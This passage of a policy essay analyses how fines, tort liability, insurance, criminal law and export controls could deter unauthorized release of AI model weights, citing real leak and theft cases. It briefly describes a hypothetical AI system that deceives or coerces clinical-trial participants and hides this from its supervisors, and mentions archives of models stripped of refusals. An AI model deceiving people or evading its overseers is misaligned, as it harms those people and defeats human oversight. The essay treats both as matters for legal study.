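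The same test gives different results for companies of different sizes. Suppose that releasing a model's weights would cause $1 billion of harm, and that the chance of punishment is again 50 percent. The fine must then be $2 billion for the expected fine to equal the harm. A company worth $50 billion can pay that, but a company worth $20 million can lose at most $20 million, so its expected loss is $10 million, or 1 percent of the harm. If its owners think a release would bring in more than $10 million from investors and customers, they have a financial reason to go ahead.

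A large company could put itself in the same position by giving the model to a subsidiary with few assets. Courts sometimes make the owners of such a company pay its debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Shavell lists this as one possible remedy. It would help only if the small company had a richer parent company.

Shavell shows that a shortage of assets also affects how carefully a company behaves. He gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant, where an accident could cause billions in losses. Because the utility can lose only its $100 million, it may build the plant when it should not and then spend too little on safety.

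An AI company faces a similar choice about how well to protect its weights. Suppose better security would cost $5 million and cut the chance of a theft that does $1 billion of harm from 3 percent to 1 percent. The security is worth buying for society, because it reduces the expected harm by $20 million. Whether the company would buy it depends on the liability rule and on the company's assets, since it cannot pay more than it has. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was, so the security saves it 2 percent of its assets on average. It would gain from buying the security only if it had more than about $250 million. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care pays nothing, so the security saves it 3 percent of its assets on average, and the threshold falls to about $167 million. A company worth $20 million would not gain from buying the security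 under either rule.

Shavell's argument favors negligence over strict liability when companies have limited assets, which conflicts with the leading proposal for AI liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Gabriel Weil (2024), a law professor at Touro University, argues for strict liability. He says a negligence rule would only make AI developers adopt well-established safety practices, whereas a company that must pay for any harm has a reason to find better ones. Shavell assumes that the court knows how much care is enough. That assumption is weak for frontier AI, where Weil thinks nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems safe. But strict liability gives a company the incentive Weil describes only up to the amount it can pay.

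Even very large companies can be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes that nobody could pay for. Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $10 billion. A company worth $50 billion can lose at most that amount, so its expected liability is only $500 million. If it would earn $2 billion from the release, the threat of damages will not deter it. Weil also wrote in the magazine *Noema* that once a company faces bankruptcy, it has no financial reason to care how much more harm it might do.

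Money could still deter the large company if a law penalized the release itself, whether or not a catastrophe followed. With a 50 percent chance of punishment and a gain of $2 billion, any fine above $4 billion would be enough, and the company could pay it. Statutory caps on fines are a bigger obstacle here than the company's assets. Even the European Union's maximum of 3 percent of worldwide sales would exceed $4 billion only if the company's sales exceeded about $133 billion.

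Prison could still matter in a large company, because the people who make its decisions don't pay its fines. A founder might want to publish a model for fame or principle and leave the shareholders to pay the fine. Polinsky and Shavell argue that it can make sense to threaten an employee with jail even when the employer can afford the fine. Their example is bid-rigging, in which companies that are supposed to compete for a contract secretly agree on their bids. The threat of a pay cut or dismissal may not be enough to stop an employee from doing this.

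### What a prison sentence costs

The theory itself supports critics of prison, since Becker and his successors treat prison as a last resort because of its cost. Whether that cost is worthwhile depends mostly on how harmful the release would be. Suppose a ten-year sentence costs the state $500,000 and is as bad for the prisoner as losing $1.5 million, so that it costs society $2 million. If a typical leak would do $1 billion of harm, the law would break even if it prevented one leak for every 500 people imprisoned. If the leaked model is hardly more dangerous than those already public, and the harm is only $1 million, the law would have to prevent two leaks for each prisoner. That is unlikely if prosecutors catch a large share of leakers.

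In theory, the threat of prison could deter people at almost no cost. Polinsky and Shavell show that if the law punishes only people who are at fault, and courts make no mistakes, everyone whom the threat can deter obeys and nobody needs to serve a sentence. In practice, mistaken acquittals weaken the threat by making a leak less risky. Mistaken convictions also weaken it, because an engineer who thinks prosecutors might blame her for a colleague's leak has less to gain by not leaking the file herself. Since prison is so costly, Polinsky and Shavell prefer to reserve it for people at fault. By the same reasoning, a law on model weights should not imprison someone who had no way of knowing that the release was illegal.

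A very long prison sentence for every kind of leak could also make some leaks worse. A kidnapper may also think about killing the victim, and the law should leave the kidnapper a reason not to. Economists call this marginal deterrence. An engineer who would get 20 years for either sending the weights to one buyer or posting them on a public website has no legal reason to choose the less damaging leak. Legislators who want to preserve that reason have to punish the lesser leak less, but the lighter penalty will deter fewer people from committing it.

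Lighter sentences for people who confess could limit the damage after a leak. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the authorities can impose a $1,000 fine only one time in ten, so the expected fine is $100. An offender who can confess and pay $99 will do so, and deterrence barely falls. Early confession could be especially valuable with model weights. If an engineer who leaks weights reports the upload within an hour, there may be only a few copies to find, and the hosting website can remove its copy before many people see it. If she faces a 50 percent chance of conviction, a penalty slightly under half the usual one should be enough to persuade her to confess.

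### Penalties that do not wait for harm

People who would rather not use prison have proposed several ways to make civil sanctions work better. One is to punish a dangerous act whether or not it causes harm. Polinsky and Shavell describe a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank with a 10 percent chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. If the company pays only after a spill, it must be able to pay $10 million, but a fine for using the tank need only be $1 million, the expected harm.

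The same reasoning makes a large difference for a small AI company. Suppose its release has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm. Damages would give the company the right incentive only if it had $1 billion to pay them. A penalty for the release itself could be set at the expected harm of $10 million, which a company worth $20 million can pay. A company that publishes the weights under its own name is also easy to catch, so the authorities have little need to raise the penalty to allow for offenders who escape. Such a penalty could deter many owners from releasing their own models without legally required permission.

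A fine based on expected harm works much less well for leaks. The engineer in the example has $300,000, far less than $10 million, and she will try to hide. A regulator would also have to estimate the harm in advance. Polinsky and Shavell note that an act's expected harm can be hard to calculate, while its actual harm is easier to measure afterward. For a new model, experts might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a hundred or one in a million, which would change the penalty by a factor of 10,000.

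### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil wants to use private lawsuits to make companies pay for catastrophes that have not happened. Courts can already award punitive damages on top of a victim's compensation, and he would have them do so when an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000, so the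 company would pay for the risk it took even though the catastrophe never happened.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for one victim's share, S:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total loss that courts can compensate. EP measures how much the company would reduce the risk of catastrophe by preventing this victim's type of injury. It is 1 if steps that halve the injury also halve that risk. EA is the average of the same measure over all compensable injuries. In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion, each victim has one hundredth of the losses, and EP/EA is 1, so each victim would get $20 million. If preventing a certain injury reduced the risk of catastrophe only half as much as average, a victim with that injury would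 get half as much.

The hardest figure to estimate is N. Weil suggests that researchers test whether a model can cause each type of catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so, then add up the expected harm. He admits that this is difficult, but argues that any policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury will know more after an accident than a regulator would before one. Existing law is another obstacle. Courts generally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and the Constitution limits the ratio of punitive damages to compensation. In the clinical trial, that ratio is 200 to 1. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the malice or recklessness requirement.

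Published weights would make the formula harder to use. Weil expects a company to withdraw a faulty system after the first accident, so that a court can add up the losses and calculate CT. People could go on causing harm with published weights for years, and the first victims' share of the total would be unclear.

Weil's proposal also depends on the company's ability to pay. A company worth $20 million cannot pay $2 billion, whether in punitive damages or compensation. For an engineer with $300,000, the extra damages would change nothing. Weil acknowledges other gaps. If smaller accidents are unlikely to precede a catastrophe, there may be no near misses to sue over. Foreign courts may not enforce the judgments. Some harms are too indirect for a court to trace. Weil thinks a court might hold Meta liable if terrorists used a modified version of its published model to build a biological weapon.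 He does not think a court could hold Meta liable if Chinese companies learned from the model, their progress pushed OpenAI to hurry, and OpenAI then released something dangerous. He concludes that some direct regulation of open-source release may be needed.

### Mandatory insurance

A legislature could make companies buy liability insurance before they release a model, as most US states do for car owners. An insurer would base the premium on the harm it expected to pay for. If a release had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, the premium would be about $10 million, plus the insurer's costs. A company that expected to earn $6 million from the release would keep its weights private, and one that expected to earn $15 million would go ahead. A small company would then take account of the full expected harm even if it did not have $1 billion to pay in damages.

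Shavell also considers requiring companies to have enough assets to pay for any harm they might do, but finds this too blunt. Suppose a chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but its expected loss is only $100,000. A law requiring every owner to have $2 million would exclude some who would gladly have paid the $100,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that insurance requirements can also exclude some people with few assets. An insurance requirement for AI might exclude university groups and small open-source developers, even when their models carried little risk, if insurers were unsure how to price that risk.

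Insurance may also make companies less careful. A fully insured company has no financial reason to take care unless its insurer can see how careful it is and charge careful companies less, whereas an uninsured company at least risks its own assets. An insurer could check whether a company had tested its model and could inspect the security around its weights. After publication, it would have much less to inspect, because strangers would be altering and using the model where the insurer couldn't see them. It also could not limit its losses by making the company stop.

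The insurance market also limits how much harm companies can cover. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview by Daniel Filan, Weil said that, as he understood it, insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. Filan calculated that this would cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million that US agencies assign to a life. Weil's paper assumes that companies could insure against harms of up to $1 trillion, but he told Filan that the true limit was an open question. He would start with a low limit and let companies show that they could buy more coverage, with punitive damages covering the risk above the limit.

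Weil would require more insurance for more dangerous models. A company that could find neither an insurer nor investors willing to put up the money instead could not deploy the model. He opposes copying the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires US nuclear power companies to buy insurance but limits their liability, because the public then bears the risk of the worst accidents. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in February 2026 at which he would present a plan that still combined strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's capabilities, and punitive damages.

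Under such a plan, the insurer can screen only the companies that apply for coverage, and leakers will not apply. Someone who publishes a model without insurance breaks the law, but the state still needs a sanction for that violation. A fine for being uninsured will deter a person with few assets no better than a fine for the release.

### Making the laboratory pay for a leak

When the person who causes harm has too little money to pay for it, the law can make a richer party pay. Employers already pay for much of the harm their staff cause by accident. Shavell explains that this reduces risk if the employer has assets at stake and can control what its staff do. An AI laboratory usually meets both conditions better than a single engineer. It can limit how many people can copy the weights, require two people to approve each copy, and block large uploads.

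This liability does not usually cover deliberate leaks, but a legislature could extend it to any harm done with leaked weights, whoever leaked them. A laboratory worth $50 billion that faced a 2 percent chance each year of a leak causing $1 billion of harm would then expect to lose $20 million a year, and would have a reason to spend up to that amount annually to prevent leaks entirely. Strangers would still have trouble proving that the leaked copy caused their loss, which would reduce the incentive.

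The laboratory can pass some of this incentive on to its engineers. Many technology companies pay staff partly in shares that they receive over several years. If the engineer with $300,000 were also due $1.7 million in shares, and had a 50 percent chance of losing everything, her expected loss would be $1 million. That would deter her as much as the 11.3 years in prison. A laboratory may also be able to dismiss someone on weaker evidence than a jury needs to convict, so she could be more likely to lose her shares than to go to prison. The threat would do little to deter an engineer who has already received her shares or was never due many.

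Liability may also discourage a laboratory from looking for leaks. Polinsky and Shavell cite Jennifer Arlen's 1994 work on how companies may have a reason to stop monitoring employees if finding and reporting their offenses makes the company liable. A laboratory that finds signs of a leak might say nothing and hope that nobody traces the file back to it. Lawmakers could lessen the problem by reducing liability for laboratories that report quickly, for the same reason that they might treat a confessing engineer more lightly.

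Some leaks would happen no matter how much a laboratory had to pay. Weil accepts that AI companies may be unable to protect their models against hackers working for a foreign state, and suggests security rules and direct government help. A laboratory with little money would itself be judgment-proof. Laboratories also have little control over an engineer who has already left with a copy of the weights. She has no salary or unvested shares to lose, and a civil court could take only her $300,000.

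## Leakers, thieves and people who give weights away

No public case yet matches the engineer who sells her employer's weights for $1 million. The people behind the two best-known leaks of model weights seem to have earned nothing from them, and the engineer in the most prominent AI theft prosecution took chip designs and software, not weights. These cases still help show whom prison might deter, because the people involved had different motives and different chances of escape.

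### Two leaks without a prosecution

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to approved researchers under a license that allowed only noncommercial use. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but people kept sharing the files. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to criticize how loosely the company had controlled the model. In July, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. Prosecutors have announced no charges over the LLaMA leak.

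The second leak involved Mistral, a French AI company. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled Mistral's. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. He did not threaten to sue, and he joked on the page hosting the file that the uploader might consider giving Mistral credit.

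A crime limited to frontier models would have covered neither leak. The largest LLaMA model took less than a hundredth of the 10^26 operations that most US bills use as their threshold, and Mistral's was far below it too. Prosecutors would also have struggled under existing law, because they usually need the owner's help to prove that a file was a trade secret. Mensch had said publicly that Mistral distributed the old model "quite openly", and Meta had little reason to pursue the matter once it was giving away a better model.

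The Mistral leaker probably also did not weigh a penalty against a gain. Someone who shares a file out of enthusiasm may not think about punishment, and a clear warning from the employer might have done more to prevent the leak than the threat of a longer prison sentence.

### The conviction of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, more closely fits the engineer who steals for profit. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) lists among the files designs for Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed a senior job with one Chinese company and founded another. According to the indictment, he pasted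 text from Google's files into a note-taking app and converted the notes to PDFs, and Google did not confront him until December 2023.

On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on August 20 because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

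Ding still faced up to ten years on each remaining count. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months minus one day, with two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

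A sentence like Ding's would deter the hypothetical engineer much less than the ten-year maximum suggests. Suppose she expects that, if convicted, she would pay about $214,000 and serve a year in prison, which is as bad for her as losing $150,000. If she can hide the $1 million, she comes out ahead even if conviction is certain, because her total loss is equivalent to only $364,000. If investigators would find the money, conviction would raise her loss to about $1.36 million, so the sentence would deter her only if she puts her chance of conviction at about 73 percent or more.

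Ding may have received a short sentence partly because prosecutors offered no evidence, according to The Wire China, that he had forwarded the files to anybody. But other defendants have also received much less than the maximum. The US Department of Justice announced sentences of eight months for a former Broadcom engineer who took chip secrets and six months for a man who possessed a stolen chip design. A professor whom a judge found guilty of both economic espionage and theft got 18 months, according to Mealey's *Professor Sentenced To 18 Months' Imprisonment For Stealing Trade Secrets* (2020). The longest of these terms, also announced by the Department, was 46 months for an engineer who took military technology for detecting missile launches.

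Judges have been harsher when someone sold dangerous software. Peter Williams, a manager at a unit of the defense contractor L3Harris that made hacking tools, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to selling at least eight of them to a Russian broker. He had received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to just over seven years. If the engineer expected that sentence and the loss of both her savings and the $1 million, about a 42 percent chance of conviction would deter her.

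Some AI engineers also have much more than $300,000 to lose in a civil suit. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking secrets as he left for a job at OpenAI. It alleged that he had recently sold about $7 million of its stock. For a person with $7 million, a 15 percent chance of losing everything outweighs a $1 million payment. The judgment-proof argument applies mainly to junior staff, contractors and people at outside organizations that have received the weights.

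### What existing criminal law covers

Prosecutors in the United States can choose among several laws, which differ mainly in what the accused must have intended.

| Law | Whom it fits best | Motive or knowledge required | Usual maximum for a first offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage, section 1831 | A person who takes secrets for a foreign state | Intent or knowledge that a foreign government or its agent will benefit | 15 years |
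| Theft of trade secrets, section 1832 | An insider who sells secrets | Intent that someone other than the owner benefit economically, and intent or knowledge that the owner will be harmed | 10 years |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | A hacker who breaks in | Intentional access without authorization | 5 years if the data is worth over $5,000 |
| California Penal Code, section 499c | An insider in California | Intent to deprive the owner of control, or to use the secret or let another use it | 3 years |
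| Criminal copyright law | A person who copies protected works without payment | Willful infringement | 3 years |

Chhabria's ruling depended on the difference between the top two rows. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government. Selling weights to a private Chinese company would therefore ordinarily be theft, not espionage.

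The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act reaches hackers much more easily than insiders. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a Georgia police sergeant who had searched a license-plate database in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not people who misuse access they already have. An engineer whose job includes handling the weights file therefore does not violate the Act by copying the file for a bad reason, but a junior employee who uses a colleague's password to get into a restricted folder probably does.

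Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that a small group on the chat service Discord started using Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced it, partly through authorized contractors' accounts and access keys. If that is right, the group used the model without permission but did not take the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access.

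### The leaker who earns nothing

Section 1832 is a poor fit for an engineer who posts weights online because she believes everyone should have them. To convict her, prosecutors must prove that she intended someone to benefit economically, although they need only prove that she knew the owner would be harmed. They could point to the startups that would build products on the free model, but she may have foreseen that companies would profit without caring whether they did. The Justice Department acknowledges in its guidance that prosecutors cannot use the section against someone who intended no one to gain financially.

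An engineer who posts a frontier model on a public website could be more exposed under section 1831. She need only know that the release will benefit a foreign government, and the benefit need not be economic. She can hardly doubt that foreign intelligence agencies will download the model. No court appears to have accepted this argument for a public leak, and Chhabria's ruling suggests that judges will want specific evidence of what the accused knew.

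Prosecutors could also charge wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper's confidential information was property, and that a reporter who secretly passed it on had defrauded his employer. Prosecutors could argue that an engineer who leaked weights she had promised to keep secret did the same. Their case would be stronger if she had lied to get the file than if she had decided to release it only after getting it.

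A similar gap in copyright law led Congress to create a new crime in the 1990s. David LaMacchia, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran an online bulletin board where people could upload commercial software and download it for free. Prosecutors put the losses at more than $1 million over about six weeks. Criminal copyright infringement then required commercial advantage or private financial gain, and LaMacchia made no money, so prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Judge Richard Stearns dismissed the case in December 1994, relying on a 1985 Supreme Court decision against stretching general theft laws to cover copyright. He thought LaMacchia's behavior was irresponsible at best, but said it was up to Congress to make it a crime.

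The No Electronic Theft Act of 1997 made it a crime to copy or distribute copyrighted works worth more than $1,000 in total within 180 days, even without payment. It also widened "financial gain" to include receiving other copyrighted works, which covers people who swap files. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or three years for at least ten copies worth $2,500 or more. In 2005 Congress added an offense that closely resembles a leak of unreleased weights. It carries up to three years in prison for putting an unreleased film, song or program on a public network, even without profit.

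Congress also broadened trade-secret law after a failed prosecution. Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, copied the bank's trading code before he moved to a competitor. A federal appeals court overturned his conviction in 2012, partly because the bank used the code internally and did not plan to sell it. Within a year Congress extended section 1832 to secrets related to services as well as products. Without that change, the section might not have covered the theft of weights that a company kept on its own servers.

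Prosecutors probably cannot rely on criminal copyright law to punish the unauthorized release of model weights. US copyright protects human authorship, and it is unsettled whether numbers that a computer produces during training qualify. Prosecutors would also have to put a retail value on a file that nobody has ever sold.

State law leaves a smaller gap. Under California's section 499c, prosecutors do not have to prove an economic motive, because intent to deprive the owner of control over the secret is enough. Many of the leading US laboratories are in California, so an unpaid leaker there already risks prison, though for much less time than under federal law. The case for a new federal crime is strongest for leaks in states with narrower laws and for people willing to serve three years in prison to release weights.

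### Whether prison deters

Criminologists' research on deterrence gives little support to very long sentences. In his review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Daniel Nagin concluded that the evidence that a higher chance of arrest deters crime is far more consistent than the evidence that harsher punishment does, and that lengthening already long sentences adds little deterrence.

Two of the studies behind this view show how large the difference can be. After a terrorist attack in Buenos Aires in 1994, police began guarding Jewish and Muslim institutions around the clock. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found about 75 percent fewer car thefts on the guarded blocks than elsewhere. David Lee and Justin McCrary studied young people in Florida, whose expected sentences rise sharply when they turn 18 and become subject to the adult courts. Their offending fell by only about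 2 percent at 18, a change small enough to be chance.

Longer sentences sometimes deter crime. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied California's three-strikes law, under which people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years for another felony. They estimated that it cut arrests in this group by 17 to 20 percent. But a 2017 research review by Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary found stronger evidence that policing deters crime than that harsher sentences do. In a separate study of large US cities, they estimated that 10 percent more police reduced violent crime by about 3.4 percent and property crime by about 1.7 percent.

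These studies mostly concern street crime, and an AI engineer is probably older, better informed and more afraid of losing a career than the typical street offender. They also mostly compare longer prison sentences with shorter ones, so they do not show that a fine deters as well as a short sentence. For the release of weights, they support a modest prison term with a high chance of detection over a threat of 20 years.

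Laboratories control much of the chance that a leaker or thief is caught. Ding copied files for a year before Google confronted him, whereas Mistral had put a watermark in the model it shared and could trace the leak to a customer within days. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make large developers publish a plan for protecting unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. That could make punishment more certain without changing any sentence.

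People who leak out of conviction may be harder to deter with either criminal or civil sanctions. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists classified documents about surveillance in 2013. He wrote to them, "I understand that I will be made to suffer for my actions." The charges against him carry up to 30 years in prison, but he reached Russia, which later granted him citizenship. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, received a 35-year sentence in August 2013 for giving hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks. She left prison in 2017 after President Obama shortened her sentence.

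Manning later faced civil sanctions too. In 2019 a judge held her in civil contempt for refusing to testify before a grand jury about WikiLeaks. She spent most of a year in jail and was fined $256,000, but still did not testify.

Jack Teixeira belongs in a different group from the other two. He was a 21-year-old in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who shared classified documents with a chat group on Discord, apparently to impress his friends. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in November 2024. Manning's sentence had not deterred him, but a good system for monitoring access might have. Colleagues had noticed him looking at material he did not need.

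These cases cannot show that prison fails to deter leaks, because nobody can count the people who thought about leaking and decided not to. Millions of Americans hold security clearances and very few leak, though vetting and loyalty explain some of that. An engineer who believes in open models also has a lawful alternative that Snowden and Manning lacked. She can work for a company that publishes its weights, which makes it less tempting to risk even a few years in prison.

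### Beyond the reach of US prosecutors

A Chinese company that publishes its own model in China commits no crime under US law. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open-weight models and is closing the gap with the United States. US courts presume that Congress does not mean to regulate conduct abroad unless it says so clearly. Congress could explicitly cover such releases, but the United States has no extradition treaty with China or Russia, and most countries extradite people only for acts that are also crimes under their own laws.

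This weakens the case for imprisoning Americans who release similar models, because prison prevents little harm when an equally capable model is already public. A criminal law would matter most for models well ahead of anything foreign developers have published, and while that lead lasted.

US prosecutors have more success against foreigners who steal in the United States or travel to countries that cooperate with US authorities. In 2018 Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who was trying to obtain aircraft engine secrets from GE Aviation, and Belgium extradited him to the United States. He was sentenced to 20 years in prison in 2022 but returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

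An insider with foreign backing may plan to leave before anyone notices. In October 2026, FBI agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, on a charge of unlawfully intercepting conversations. Prosecutors allege that he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). They also say his wife and infant son had already flown to Saudi Arabia on tickets that a Saudi military official bought, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. A judge ordered him held in custody. The maximum sentence is five years, but if the allegations are true, that mattered less than how quickly OpenAI found the device.

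Sanctions can hurt some foreign recipients without a trial. Under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, the government can freeze the US assets of foreigners involved in serious trade-secret theft and stop Americans from dealing with them. It first used the Act in February 2026, against the broker that had bought Williams's hacking tools (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026). In October it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Sanctions have less effect on a company with no US assets or customers, and because the Act requires a theft, it doesn't cover a foreign developer that publishes its own work.

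Some foreign companies may not need the weights. In *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*, Rozen and Vicens (2026) report that US officials accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A person can do this through an ordinary customer account, and a law against releasing weights would not cover it.

Anonymous re-uploaders are a problem within the country too. Anyone who downloads a file over BitTorrent can also distribute it, and many downloaders live abroad or hide their addresses. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for software developers, describes a members-only archive that held 33 openly published models on November 30, 2026. In 23 of them, someone had removed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model that has only one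 remaining copy, which encourages them to preserve files that are about to disappear. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises a similar service with links that "can never be taken down".

These archives appear to hold models that their owners chose to publish, so most of this sharing may be lawful. But the same methods would work for a leaked model. Between 2003 and 2008, the US music industry tried to deter this kind of copying by suing or threatening to sue about 35,000 people for sharing songs. It abandoned the campaign while file sharing was still common. One of those people, Jammie Thomas-Rasset, ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs and said she could not pay. Criminal penalties for unpaid copying existed throughout that period and did not stop it.

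The threat of prison is much more likely to deter the few people who can access the weights before they become public than people who re-upload them afterward. Prosecutors could charge a few re-uploaders to deter others, but those who simply repost a public file may have a free-speech defense.

### Reporting a danger without releasing the weights

An engineer who believes her employer's model is dangerous can warn others with test results, emails or her own account. She rarely needs to hand over the weights, and publishing them would spread the danger she wants to report.

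Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover public uploads. It also has a serious gap for AI, because a company can build a dangerous model without breaking any law, and the immunity does not protect an engineer who reports such a model.

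California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* notes that it protects whistleblowers at frontier developers and requires internal channels for reports. An employee may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain managers about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken another law. But the main protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the servers and learns of the same danger might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly covers violations of law. Neither the federal immunity nor SB 53's protection covers an employee who goes to the press.

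In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect AI industry employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which extends to breaches of the AI Act, goes further because it can also protect someone who goes public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. The person must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. An engineer could meet that test by publishing a suppressed safety evaluation, but it is hard to think of a breach that only publishing the weights would reveal.

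## Export-control crimes as a model

Most of the criminal laws that a leaker faces today protect the owner of the weights, so they do not apply to an owner that releases its own model. Export-control law does apply to owners, so a company that sends its own product abroad without a required license can be fined, and the people responsible can go to prison. This makes it a natural model for a law that punishes releasing weights without the state's permission.

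The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It covers "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which of them need a license and for which countries.

### One list of offenses, two kinds of punishment

Congress put the criminal and civil penalties for export violations in a single section of the U.S. Code, *§ 4819. Penalties*. The section first lists unlawful acts, such as violating an export regulation, order or license, attempting a violation, or helping someone else commit one. For most of these acts, the government can impose a civil penalty without proving what the person knew or intended. If the person acted willfully, the same act is also a crime.

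| | Civil penalty | Criminal sanction |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | None for most violations | Willful |
| Who decides | The Commerce Department, after an agency hearing | A court, after a jury trial or guilty plea |
| Maximum fine | $300,000 before inflation adjustments, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more | $1 million |
| Other consequences | Loss of licenses; a ban on exporting controlled items | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of the proceeds and the exported item; up to 10 years without export licenses |

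Suppose sending a certain model's weights to Singapore required a license. An engineer who copied the file to a company server there without knowing the rule would expose her employer to a civil penalty. If she made the copy after a compliance officer told her it needed a license, she could face up to 20 years in prison.

The civil maximum suits sales better than gifts because it can be twice the sale price. A company that illegally sold weights to a foreign customer for $50 million could owe $100 million. If it gave them away, it could owe at most the fixed amount for each violation, now about $374,000 according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. The newspaper quotes an official who thinks that even for ordinary exports the Act's fines "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors".

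### How a case reaches each track

Commerce Department agents investigate export violations and can make arrests. The department can impose civil penalties itself, but only the Justice Department can prosecute. Prosecutors look for signs of willfulness, such as false shipping documents or ignored warnings. A company that reports its own violation can often avoid prosecution. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the Justice Department requires that the company disclose the misconduct voluntarily, cooperate fully and put things right promptly, and that there be no aggravating circumstances.

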